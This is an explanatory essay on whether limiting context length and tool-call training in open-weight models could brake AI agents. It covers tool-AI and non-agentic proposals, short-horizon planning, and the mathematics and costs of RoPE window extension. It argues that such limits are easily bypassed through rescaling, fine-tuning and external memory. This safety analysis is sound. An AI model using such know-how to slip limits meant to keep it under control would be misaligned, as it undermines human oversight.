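# Short context windows and missing tool interfaces as limits on AI agents, and the cost of removing them

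## How a language model becomes an agent, and why its window and interface might limit it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment. A program picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process until the answer is complete. People can also connect the model to programs that use some of its output to open files, run searches or execute code, then return the results to the model. This arrangement is called an AI agent, and it lets the same model carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

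How well a model works as an agent depends a good deal on how much text it can take into account at once and whether its developer trained it to issue commands in a form that other software can read. These features have little to do with how much the model has learned. A developer who publishes a model could deliberately limit both. The model would still translate, explain and answer questions, but it would be awkward to run on long tasks. How much such limits would hold agents back, and how much it would cost someone with a copy of the model to remove them, depends on how the parts of an agent fit together.

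### Tokens, windows and weights

Language models work on tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of whole words, word fragments, punctuation marks and spaces. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can take into account at once. A window of 4,096 tokens, a common size in 2023, holds about 3,000 English words. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested models with windows of one to two million tokens, about 250 to 500 times as large.

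The window is also the only place a model by itself keeps track of its current task, because its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change while it runs. As *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) points out, the model loses everything specific to a session, including tool outputs and intermediate reasoning, when the session ends or the window runs out.

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access also controls the window and the interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them, and train the model further on a comparatively small set of examples (fine-tuning). LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. Suppose a weight matrix W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, or 25 million numbers. LoRA replaces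 W with W + BA, where B has 5,000 rows and r columns and A has r rows and 5,000 columns. With r = 8, B and A together hold 80,000 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many as W, and only those need training.

### One repair job, counted in tokens

An agent needs a harness, an ordinary program that sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and adds the results to the text before sending everything again. For example, a user might ask an agent to fix a 150-line program that computes invoices and fails one of its tests. The harness first sends the model 600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, along with the user's 60-token request. The numbers in this example are invented but realistic for a small Python project.

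| Step | Model writes | Harness adds | Tokens in window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 660 (instructions and request) | 660 |
| 1. Read the file | 80 | 1,500 (the 150 lines) | 2,240 |
| 2. Run the tests | 60 | 700 (error report) | 3,000 |
| 3. Edit the file | 250 | 50 (confirmation) | 3,300 |
| 4. Run the tests again | 60 | 700 (new error report) | 4,060 |

After four steps, 36 tokens remain. The new report shows that the original bug is gone and that it had been masking a rounding error, but the 60-token call needed to reopen the file no longer fits. Either the software refuses to continue, or the harness drops the oldest text, which is the instructions and the task. Tool results take up 2,950 tokens of the total, while the model's own writing takes up only 450.

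Working harnesses are designed for much larger windows than this. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allows 25,000 tokens for a single file read, six times the entire window in the example, according to *Context management in agent harnesses*, an engineering article from Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI systems. The agent OpenClaw limits tool results to 16,000 characters or 30 percent of the window, whichever is smaller, and normally keeps the beginning of a result that is too long. In a 4,096-token window, that limit is about 1,230 tokens, so roughly the last 27 lines of the invoice program would be cut, possibly including the bug.

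Other kinds of work fill a window faster. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) tests a coding agent that steers a robot arm over hundreds of steps. Each tool call adds its result to the record and each observation adds an image, so the record reaches tens of thousands of tokens before the arm nears the obstacle it must avoid. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens cover at most half an hour of work for an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. At that rate, 4,096 tokens cover about seven seconds.

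### What the interface does

The table takes for granted that the harness understood every command. Three pieces of machinery normally see to that.

A model receives instructions, requests, earlier answers and tool results as a single sequence of tokens. The chat template separates them with markers. Developers fine-tune the model on text in this format, which teaches it to stop at the end of its turn. A model without that training may keep writing. For example, after writing a command to run tests, it can go on to write a plausible error report, because output tends to follow a command in its training text. It can then change the code to fix an error that the tests never reported.

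Tool-call tokens are special vocabulary items that mark where a command begins and ends. The harness executes the text between the opening and closing tokens. Ordinary prose never contains these tokens, so they identify commands unambiguously. Without them, the harness has to look for a pattern in plain text, where a remark such as "you could run the tests again at this point" may look much like a command to run them.

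Between the markers, the harness requires structured output, usually an object in JSON, a strict notation for data, that names the tool and its arguments. The edit in step 3 is hard to write this way because it contains several lines of code. Quotation marks and line breaks in that code must be escaped, which means writing them as `\"` and `\n`, and one unescaped quotation mark makes the whole command unreadable.

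The damage from such mistakes depends heavily on the harness. Suppose one call in ten is malformed, mistakes are independent, and the harness stops at the first one. A five-call task then succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, and a fifty-call task with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. If the harness instead returns an error message and lets the model try again, each call needs 1/0.9 attempts on average, so the fifty-call task takes about 11 percent more calls but otherwise proceeds normally. Retries help much less if the model makes the same mistake with quotation marks every time. Unless the harness deletes failed attempts, a poor interface also leaves less room in an already short window. A 60-token call and a 40-token error message take up 100 tokens, which the window in the example did not have room for at the end.

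The harness can also prevent format errors through constrained decoding, in which the software that runs the model blocks, at each step, any token that would break the format. This guarantees a readable command, though not a sensible one, and requires no change to the weights. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) covers it both as a standard way to generate text and as a feature of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models.

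### From tool AI to limits as brakes

The idea that an AI system might be safer if it only gave answers predates today's language models. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed it in a 2011 exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn. He presented it to a wider public in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The critique compares two kinds of program, agents and tools. Both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, who may use it or not, as Google Maps displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky expected that general AI could be built as a tool because, in nearly all existing software, calculation and execution are separate steps,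 and a programmer can leave out the second.

However, separate steps are just as easy to join. "Tools can be used to build agents," wrote one commenter under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reproduces the passage, and others added that demand for agents would not go away. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that tool AI shares many of the specification and safety difficulties that agents have. Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even a tool that is safe in itself can be misused. A language model fits Karnofsky's description of a tool rather well, because the model calculates and the harness executes. But with an open-weight model, whoever downloads it, rather than its programmer, chooses whether to leave execution out.

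Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the most developed recent proposal for a non-agentic system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They break agency down into three components, each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They argue that dangerous agency needs all three, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Their "Scientist AI" would only estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a question and some context. It would carry no memory from one query to the next, because an agent needs a persistent state to maintain a goal. They also list cruder ways to reduce the danger of systems that do act, such as ensuring that a system can plan only over a short horizon, which would limit its ability to form complex and dangerous plans.

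Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could undo the design by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers with outside software and putting the new observations into the next query, which is the agent loop of the invoice example. Their defence combines laws and treaties with a second copy of the system that estimates the risk of harm and withholds answers above a threshold. Withholding answers works on a server that its owner controls, but a person who runs downloaded weights can leave the second copy out. In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit through which Bengio's team pursues the idea, announced a mathematical safety case for it in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The case is for a system that makes honest predictions and has no goals of its own, and it does not depend on the size of the context window.

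Nobody appears to have published a proposal to cap the context length of released models. The closest proposals from 2026 concern stored memory. *What should AI forget?* (2026), for instance, calls for a standard rule about which information from a conversation may enter an assistant's lasting record of its user. The case for using short windows and missing interfaces to limit agents therefore has to be reconstructed, roughly as follows. Long tasks produce long histories. A model that cannot hold its history loses track of its instructions and of what it has already tried, and a model that has not been trained to use a tool interface gets some of its commands wrong, so errors accumulate as the task grows. Short questions avoid both problems. A developer could thus release a model that is still useful for answering questions but much less useful as an autonomous worker.

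In Bengio and colleagues' terms, a missing interface makes affordances harder to use, and a short window reduces the memory available for practical reasoning. Neither removes goals. They observe that even a language model without further tuning can be used in a goal-directed way if the surrounding software writes the goal into the input at every step.

### A short window is not a short planning horizon

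A short context window and the short planning horizon that Bengio and colleagues recommend limit different things, though they are easy to confuse. A precise model of short-horizon planning helps to distinguish them.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) defines an agent that acts indefinitely but looks only N time steps ahead when choosing each action. An ordinary planning agent chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward over the whole future, E(Σ γᵗRₜ), where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards. Holtman's agent plans in an imagined world where the sum stops after N steps. If N is 10 and an action reduces reward now but increases it at step 50, the calculation includes only the reduction, so the agent never takes the action for the sake of the later reward, however large.

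Holtman sees three advantages in this. The agent will not develop new capabilities that are useful only after the horizon, so overseers have less to anticipate. Mistakes in how the reward function values the far future do no immediate harm. And if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

All of these come from what the agent values, which the context window does not affect. The window limits how much text the model can use when it chooses its next action, but a goal that is years away may take only twenty tokens to write down. A model with a million-token window might only suggest the next move in a chess game, while a model with a 4,096-token window might work through a ten-month plan one item at a time, if something outside the model stores the plan.

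That something can be a text file. Suppose that in the invoice job the harness clears the window after step 4 and keeps only a 60-token note: discount bug fixed, rounding test still fails, look at lines 100 to 130 next. The window then holds the 660 tokens it started with plus the note, 720 in all, which leaves 3,376 free. If the instructions and notes take n tokens and the largest single step takes s, the harness can repeat this indefinitely as long as n + s is no greater than the window. The window therefore limits how much any single step can draw on, but not the number of steps. This limit causes problems when a bug depends on five long files at once, or when the note leaves out a detail that later turns out to matter. Working from such summaries is called compaction, and how well models do it has to be measured by experiment.

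Agent designers already store information outside the window. The robot system in *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* keeps the obstacle's position there so that safety does not depend on a sentence far back in a long record. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems whose state outlasts a session, classifies stored items partly by what actions they can trigger, from evidence through preferences and skills to "executable commitment". A stored commitment is a goal that remains every time the window is cleared. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the persistent state that holds an agent to its goals from the short-term memory it reasons with. A short window restricts the short-term memory, but a file on disk supplies the persistent state. Holtman's advantages therefore do not carry over, except that an overseer, if there is one, may find a plan easier to read when it has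 to pass through written notes.

### Three conditions for a brake

A short context window or missing tool interface can restrain an open-weight model only if it reduces the model's agency, is costly to remove from the weights, and can't be bypassed from outside the model.

We can measure how much a limit reduces agency by comparing how well the same model does on long tasks with and without it. The limit should also mainly affect agents. A 4,096-token window prevents some harmless uses, such as reading a long contract or a novel in one go. If a limit hurt these uses as much as autonomous work, the model would be worse in general, and other developers' models would soon replace it.

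The cost of removal covers computing time, data and skill, along with any loss of quality the change leaves behind. It can be compared with the cost of training such a model from scratch, since a developer who releases the weights gives away the result of that training. The cost of removal may well be low, because the limit on the window lies partly in how a model represents the positions of tokens, which software can rescale, and because interfaces are a product of fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can repeat. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Stephen Casper, who studies safeguards for open-weight models, describes the aim of that research as safeguards that are robust and "run deep". A limit set by a number in a configuration file does not meet that standard. The ease of modification may also come to matter in law, because Sanders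 and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, count capabilities that a system "can easily be modified to exhibit".

A developer can work around a limit without changing the weights by putting the missing function into the harness, using notes in place of a long window, and retries and constrained decoding in place of a trained interface. Most safeguards inside a model don't face this kind of workaround. A model that lacks knowledge of a dangerous procedure cannot get it from a program that merely rearranges the model's own text, but ordinary programs handle memory and formatting well. A person who wants an agent also needs only one method that works. If removing a limit from the weights costs a thousand dollars and writing a harness that makes up for it takes an afternoon, then the limit delays that person by only an afternoon on any task where the two work equally well.

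## What the mathematics of position encoding says about the window limit

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which apply the same weights to every token and so can process a text of any length that fits in the computer's memory. A limit such as 4,096 tokens comes from training. Developers train a model on passages up to some length, and the part of the network that represents token order becomes reliable only for distances between tokens that occur in those passages. How difficult it is to lengthen the window depends largely on how that part works.

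### Order as rotation

A transformer passes information between tokens through attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query entry by entry with the token's own key, and with the key of every earlier token, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the token receives the weighted average of the values. Each layer has many attention heads, which do this in parallel.

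Scores of this kind depend on what the tokens are, not on their positions. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shows that if every token can attend to every other, shuffling the input only shuffles the output in the same way, so the network could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". It therefore needs a separate position signal, which most open-weight models now supply with rotary position embedding (RoPE), introduced by Su, Lu and colleagues in *RoFormer* (2021).

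RoPE treats the D numbers in a query or key as D/2 pairs, and each pair as an arrow in a plane. Before the comparison, it rotates every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Pair d, counting from zero, turns by θ(d) radians per token, where

θ(d) = b^(−2d/D)

and b is a constant called the base, originally 10,000. Pairs with a higher number turn more slowly.

The product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Suppose that in one pair the query's arrow points at angle u before the rotation and the key's at angle v. With the query at position m and the key at position n, the rotation moves them to u + mθ and v + nθ, so the angle between them is u − v + (m − n)θ, which depends on the positions only through their difference. Token 1,010 therefore gets the same score with token 1,007 as token 10 gets with token 7, provided the two queries are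 the same before rotation and so are the two keys.

Li compares a set of such frequencies to clocks that run at different speeds. A fast clock distinguishes neighbouring tokens but soon repeats, while a slow one hardly moves between neighbours but separates the beginning of a text from its end. A pair's wavelength, λ(d) = 2π/θ(d), is the number of tokens it needs for a full turn.

For example, Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, has D = 128, b = 10,000 and a training length L of 4,096 tokens. The fastest of its 64 pairs turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token and completes a turn every 6.3 tokens. The slowest takes about 54,400 tokens to complete a turn, so it turns only 27 degrees over the whole window.

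### Why a model fails just past its training length

If only the distances between tokens matter, a model should in principle work at any position. But *Periodic and Harmonic Periodic RoPE for Length Extrapolation in LLMs* (2026) reports that models generalise reliably only to distances seen in training, and a text of 8,000 tokens contains distances that no text of 4,096 tokens can.

For a given query and key, the score at distance x is a sum of waves, one for each pair:

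a(x) = Σ A(d) · cos(xθ(d) + φ(d))

The amplitudes A(d) and the offsets φ(d) come from the content of the two tokens. Training constrains this sum only at the distances that occur in the training passages. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) fitted such a sum to random points at distances from 0 to 2,048, the window of the first LLaMA models. The fitted curve stays roughly between −1 and 1 inside that range but passes 8,000 outside it. Since no cosine exceeds 1, the 64 amplitudes must add up to at least 8,000. The terms therefore cancel almost completely throughout the window, but nothing in the fit makes them cancel beyond it.

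A few stray attention scores can ruin a whole computation, because softmax exponentiates the scores before normalizing them into weights. Chen and colleagues describe a model with a 2,048-token window that is asked a question at position 3,000. It fails to find evidence at position 2,900, only 100 tokens back, as well as evidence at position 0. The model also scores the question's query against the keys of tokens more than 2,048 positions away, and if one of those scores is wildly high, that token takes nearly all the weight. On books, the perplexity of the unmodified 7-billion-parameter LLaMA rose from about 7 at 2,048 tokens to above 1,000 at 4,096 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better).

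The fitted curve illustrates what could happen and is not a measurement of a trained model. Chen and colleagues note that a penalty on large amplitudes removes most of the explosion from the fit, and that a similar penalty during training might soften the failure. Other work traces the failure specifically to the slow pairs. In Llama 2, pairs 46 to 63 need more than 4,096 tokens for a full turn, so these 18 pairs never reached some angles during training. In a separate analysis, *CoPE* (2026) counts 29 such pairs out of 64 and finds that the fast pairs, which complete many turns in training, remain stable at greater lengths. *Beyond Real* (2025) similarly finds that, past the training length, some slow components take negative values that never occurred during training.

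*LeRoPE* (2026) gives an example from a variant of RoPE with learned rotation speeds. The most influential band of pairs in this variant has a wavelength about 2.2 times the training length. Its contribution to the score is negative or close to zero inside the window but positive beyond it, so it raises the scores of tokens at distances the model was not trained on.

The failure is abrupt and happens without any special effort by the developer. But it comes from the angles, which the program running the model computes from a formula. The rotation speeds in an ordinary RoPE model are not trained weights, so changing them requires no training.

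### Squeezing positions into the trained range

The simplest remedy is position interpolation. To extend the window from L to L′ tokens, define the scale factor s = L′/L and give the token at position m the rotation for position m/s. With L = 4,096 and s = 16, the token at position 65,536 gets the angles of position 4,096, and neighbouring tokens stand a sixteenth of a position apart. (The main text of the YaRN paper, discussed below, prints this rule as s · m. Its appendix has the correct version, mL/L′.)

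The model has never seen a sixteenth of a position either, but this is safer because the waves can change only so much between two whole numbers. From one whole distance to the next, the fastest pair turns by 57 degrees, pair 16 by less than 6 degrees and the slowest by less than a hundredth of a degree. If the score is reasonable at distances 100 and 101, it can't be far off at 100.5.

Chen and colleagues prove that, between two neighbouring whole distances, the score differs from the straight line joining its values there by at most D · max|A| / (32 ln b), where max|A| is the largest amplitude. For D = 128 and b = 10,000, this bound is about 0.43 times the largest amplitude. The RoFormer paper gives a bound that holds at every distance, including those not seen in training, but it is at least 2D, or 256, times the largest amplitude. Chen and colleagues therefore say that the bound for interpolation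 is about 600 times smaller than the one for extrapolation.

The figure of 600 is too high. One step of the proof reverses an inequality, and correcting it gives an interpolation bound of about 0.5 times the largest amplitude, which makes the ratio about 512. The bound for extrapolation is also loose. A sum of 64 waves can never exceed 64 times the largest amplitude, and using that limit lowers the ratio to about 128. We also can't infer the size of a real model's scores from a ratio of upper bounds. The argument still holds, because it requires only that interpolated scores are tied to trained values on both sides while extrapolated scores are limited only by the amplitudes.

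A drawback of interpolation is that it shrinks the rotation between neighbouring tokens. At s = 16, the fastest pair turns by 3.6 degrees per token instead of 57. A model that learned to tell a word from its neighbour by large steps must now use small ones, even in a short text that would have fitted the old window. Chen and colleagues therefore expected some loss of performance on short texts, and they found a small one. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) puts the practical limit of the method at roughly s = 8.

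### Slowing some pairs more than others

Because only the slow pairs reach unfamiliar angles and only the fast pairs separate neighbours, it makes sense to slow down the slow pairs and leave the fast ones alone. The first method to do this appeared in June 2023 in a Reddit post by the user bloc97. A blogger known as kaiokendev had also found position interpolation independently of Meta's team. Their work suggests that extending the window doesn't take rare expertise.

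The method's name, NTK-aware scaling, refers to neural tangent kernel theory, which implies that networks have trouble learning fine detail when their inputs lack high frequencies. It replaces the base b by a larger base b′. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token whatever the base, so it stays as it was. The last pair, number D/2 − 1, should slow down by the full factor s, as under position interpolation. This requires

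b′^((D−2)/D) = s · b^((D−2)/D), and therefore b′ = b · s^(D/(D−2)).

With D = 128 and s = 16, the base rises from 10,000 to about 167,000, and nothing else is changed. Pair d then turns at s^(−2d/(D−2)) times its old speed, a factor that falls smoothly from 1 for the first pair to 1/16 for the last. Meta's Code Llama also raises the base, to one million.

Changing the base slows some pairs too little. During training, pair 48 covers 0.65 of a turn. The new base slows it to 0.12 of its old speed, but over 65,536 tokens it still covers 1.26 turns, including the third of the circle it never reached in training. Peng and colleagues observe that users must therefore set s higher than the extension they want. In this example, keeping all 18 slow pairs inside their trained range while extending the window 16 times requires an s of about 45, which slows the middle pairs more than necessary.

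A refinement called NTK-by-parts treats each pair according to the number of turns it completes in the training length, r(d) = L/λ(d). Peng and colleagues reason as follows. A pair that completes many turns can only convey how far apart two tokens are locally, and the model needs it to put nearby words in order, so it should stay untouched. A pair that completes less than one turn has a different angle for every distance, which lets the network use it as a record of absolute position. Larger distances would produce unfamiliar angles, so this pair should slow down by the full factor s. Two thresholds, α and β, separate the cases, with a ramp between them:

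γ(r) = 0 if r < α, 1 if r > β, and (r − α)/(β − α) otherwise

new speed = [(1 − γ)/s + γ] · θ(d)

For Llama models, Peng and colleagues recommend α = 1 and β = 32, which they found by experiment. Pair 32 of Llama 2 has a wavelength of 628 tokens, so it completes 6.5 turns in 4,096 tokens. Its γ is (6.5 − 1)/31, or 0.18, and its new speed is 0.82/16 + 0.18, or about 0.23, times the old one. The table compares the methods for five of the 64 pairs, again with s = 16.

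| Pair | Tokens per turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Speed after position interpolation | Speed after NTK-aware scaling | Speed after NTK-by-parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 63 | 65 | 1/16 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 1/16 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 0.65 | 1/16 | 0.12 | 1/16 |
| 63 | 54,400 | 0.08 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

NTK-by-parts leaves 21 pairs unchanged, slows 18 by the full factor and slows the other 25 by less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes it as protecting the fast pairs more strictly than a change of base does, then shifting to the slow regime more quickly.

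YaRN is NTK-by-parts with one addition, which deals with a problem that has nothing to do with angles. Softmax shares out a total weight of one, so each token tends to get less when there are more tokens. Suppose a relevant token scores 8 points higher than all the others, which score the same. Among 4,096 tokens it receives 42 percent of the weight, and among 65,536 only 4 percent. YaRN sharpens the contrast by dividing every score by a temperature t, where

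√(1/t) = 0.1 ln(s) + 1.

For s = 16 this is about 1.28, so the scores are multiplied by its square, 1.63. The lead of 8 points becomes 13, and the relevant token now receives 88 percent, more than it had in the short text. The formula does not come from a calculation like this one. Peng and colleagues fitted it to the temperatures that gave the lowest perplexity in four sizes of LLaMA, and found that it also worked fairly well for Llama 2. The correction multiplies queries and keys by 1.28, so the program can build it into the rotations it already computes, and generating text takes no extra time.

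A fixed s also affects short texts, which didn't need any scaling. Dynamic scaling avoids this by recomputing s as the text grows, with s = max(1, ℓ/L) for a current length of ℓ tokens. To save work, programs keep the keys of earlier tokens in memory. With dynamic scaling, they should store these keys unrotated, because keys stored after rotation would still have the angles of an earlier s.

### What rescaling disturbs, and ways around it

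These formulas let a released model read long texts without breaking down, but it is less certain that the model uses those texts well. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that rescaling without further training must do some damage. Heads that attend to a particular position, such as the previous token, rely mostly on fast pairs, which YaRN barely changes. Heads that search for particular content rely mostly on slow pairs. Any method that keeps the slowest pairs within their trained angles must slow them by at least a factor of s, which changes the scores of content heads, most of all at long distances. In their tests at up to twice the training length, a model with YaRN and no further training performed much like one that discarded the text that did not fit. The YaRN model's perplexity stayed low,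 but it could not find facts far back in the text.

RoPE may also have a limit that no choice of speeds removes. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) study whether an attention head can consistently score a relevant token above an irrelevant one, wherever they stand, and also change its score detectably when a token moves by one place. Over a long window, the fast pairs add up to something like random noise around zero, which sometimes reverses the ranking of the two tokens. The slow pairs are steady but hardly change from one position to the next. A head that puts more weight on fast pairs therefore distinguishes positions more precisely but ranks tokens less reliably. As the window grows, the share of fast pairs needed for precision rises, and past a certain length, under conditions that the theorem specifies, no share satisfies both requirements.

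This theorem covers a single comparison in a single head. A model has many heads, and some can specialise in content while others specialise in position, so the model's window can be longer than the length in the theorem. Wu and colleagues also use the theory to repair models. They changed the strength of the fast pairs in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and raised its accuracy on some long tasks by as much as 20 percentage points without any training.

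*Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, rescaling only the distances between faraway tokens while the model runs. Two tokens within a local range of each other, 2,048 tokens in the main tests, keep their exact RoPE distance. For tokens farther apart, the method replaces each position x with x/G, rounded down, where G is the current length divided by the trained window, rounded up. If a model with a window of 4,096 reads 65,536 tokens, G is 16. Tokens 60,000 to 60,015 then all count as position 3,750 when a distant token attends to them, though each keeps its own key and value. The last token of the text counts as position 4,095, so its distance from them is 345, well inside the trained range.

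When the text fits the original window, G is 1 and the model behaves exactly as released. When G changes mid-text, the program rotates the stored keys by the difference in angle, since two successive rotations equal one rotation by the sum of their angles. The scheme can make a farther token appear closer than a nearer one. A token 2,048 places back keeps its distance, while one 2,064 places back appears to be 129 places away. Jet-Long still made Qwen3 models markedly more accurate at up to four times their window without any training, which suggests that the distortion Gelberg and colleagues describe is often tolerable. Jet-Long refines Self-Extend, a method from *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024) in which the group size is fixed in advance.

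Gelberg and colleagues go further and remove RoPE altogether. A language model can still infer order because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets half the weight from position 2 and a hundredth from position 100, so this weight indicates the attending token's position. Earlier work had proved that a single layer can reconstruct positions exactly by this method. However, models trained from the start without position encoding do worse. Gelberg and colleagues explain that at the beginning of training, the network barely distinguishes between tokens, attention is close to even, and preferences for particular positions develop slowly, whereas RoPE supplies such preferences from the first step.

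The DroPE method therefore trains a model with RoPE and then removes it. It deletes the rotations from every layer of the finished model and trains the model a little more at its original length. SmolLM, a small open-weight model, recovered over 95 percent of its performance after fewer than 5 billion tokens of this extra training, 0.8 percent of its original training. With the rotations gone, longer texts can't produce angles that were absent from training, and the procedure needs no long documents. It is far from a complete solution. In one set of retrieval tests at twice the training length, its success rates were between 23 and 42 percent, though every form of RoPE scaling in the comparison scored lower.

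### Could a designer make the limit firmer?

RoPE would do little to help a developer who wanted to keep the window short. The developer could train the model to produce nonsense on long inputs. If that behavior depended on large rotation angles, position interpolation would bypass it, because rescaling keeps those angles from occurring. If it depended instead on the number of preceding tokens, which the network can compute without rotations, it would survive rescaling, and someone would have to remove it by fine-tuning. This is speculation, and nobody seems to have tested it.

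The limit in older models looks much firmer. *LLM Maybe LongLM* notes that GPT-3 and OPT learned a separate vector for each position and added it to the token's own vector. These vectors form a table with one row per position. BERT, an influential early language model from Google, had 512 rows, so it had no vector for position 513 and no formula that could be rescaled to produce one.

*Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) extended RoBERTa's position table from 512 rows to 4,096. With random values in the new rows, the model's prediction error was 10.3 bits per character, against 1.85 for the original model on short texts. When the new rows were filled with copies of the 512 old ones, the error was 1.96 before any further training and 1.75 after 2,000 training steps. In another run, all of RoBERTa's original weights were frozen and only the new rows were trained, which brought the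 error down to 1.85.

Copying worked so well partly because Longformer also restricts attention. Each token attends to 256 tokens on either side, and tokens with the same position vector are 512 places apart, so no token attends to two neighbours with the same vector. The sequence of positions is irregular only where row 512 is followed by a copy of row 1. *LSG Attention* (2022) repeats the table in the same way. So does *Abstractive summarization of hospitalisation histories with transformer networks* (2022), which extended BERT from 512 to 8,192 positions with three days of further training on one graphics processor. *Zero-shot Entity Linking with Efficient Long Range Sequence Modeling* (2020) lists alternatives to repetition, such as filling every new row with a copy of the last original row.

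A learned table can also be interpolated. To double its length, one can insert the average of each pair of neighbouring rows between them. Chen and colleagues mention that image-recognition models had been extended up to fourfold this way, and they expect the method to work for language models such as OPT. Removing the window limit therefore takes slightly more work with a learned table than with a change of base, because the new rows need some training.

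Other position encodings would loosen the limit. *The What, Why, and How of Context Length Extension Techniques* (Pawar, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2024) describes two. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in fixed proportion to the distance between tokens, and the scheme in Google's T5 model treats all distances beyond a threshold alike. Both give a sensible score at distances that never occurred in training.

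In fixed local attention, each token can attend only to the last w tokens, but information can travel further because each layer passes it on by up to w places. In a model with 32 layers and w = 4,096, the last token could in principle depend on text 131,072 tokens back, though only through the tokens in between. However long the text gets, such a model never has to process a distance between tokens that it wasn't trained on. It would therefore keep working past 4,096 tokens, where an ordinary RoPE model breaks down, but would gradually lose earlier information. For an agent, gradual loss is better than breakdown. The window is set by a rule in the program about which scores to compute, so anyone can widen it, but the longer distances then cause the same problem as before and need the same scaling.

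A recurrent state comes closest to a limit in the weights. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed set of numbers, which must hold everything it retains about the text. The sizes of its weight matrices determine how many numbers there are, so enlarging the state requires adding and training weights, not just changing a setting. Chen and colleagues point out that a model with this kind of memory can consult only a lossy, compressed version of what it has read. It would lose exact names, figures and lines of code from a long contract as readily as from an agent's record of its work, so the restriction would also harm ordinary users.

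It also does not prevent long tasks. A recurrent model has no maximum length, so it can run indefinitely, and a harness can give it exact details from a file when the task requires them. Developers often combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention to get exact recall with less computation. Tang and colleagues tested Jet-Long on one such hybrid, Jet-Nemotron, and extended its attention layers the same way as any other model's.

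## Experiments that lengthened the window, and what they cost

A rescaled model has to handle positions that are closer together than any in its training. In 2023, several teams measured how much further training a model needs to adjust. Such training is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. The 2023 experiments used Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training language models, while several later ones used its faster successor, the H100.

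### Rescaling first, then a thousand steps

Chen and colleagues extended the 2,048-token window of Meta's four LLaMA models, which have 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. After applying position interpolation, they trained each model for 1,000 steps on next-token prediction, using the Pile, a public collection of books, web pages, papers and code. The two smaller models reached a window of 32,768 tokens, the 33B model 16,384 and the 65B model 8,192. The runs used either 32 A100 GPUs and 64 passages per step, or 128 GPUs and 128 passages. They needed that many GPUs mainly for the memory. A run to 8,192 tokens on the smaller set-up processed about half a billion tokens, and a run to 32,768 on the larger one processed about 4.2 billion.

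The 7B model adapted within a few hundred steps. When the team rescaled it for a window of 16,384 tokens, its perplexity on books was 112 before any further training. After 200 steps it was 7.05, already better than the original model's 7.20 at 2,048 tokens, and after 1,000 steps it was 6.83. A model that uses more preceding text should predict the next word better, so the drop below 7.20 suggests that the model was making some use of the added context.

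The team also tested passkey retrieval, in which they hid a random five-digit number among repeated sentences about green grass and blue sky, and at the end asked the model for the number. They tried 32 distances, with ten numbers at each, and defined the effective window as the greatest distance reached before accuracy fell below 20 percent. In every interpolated model they tested, this equalled the full target length after 200 training steps. The test is lenient, because two correct answers out of ten are enough to pass and nothing else in the text resembles the number.

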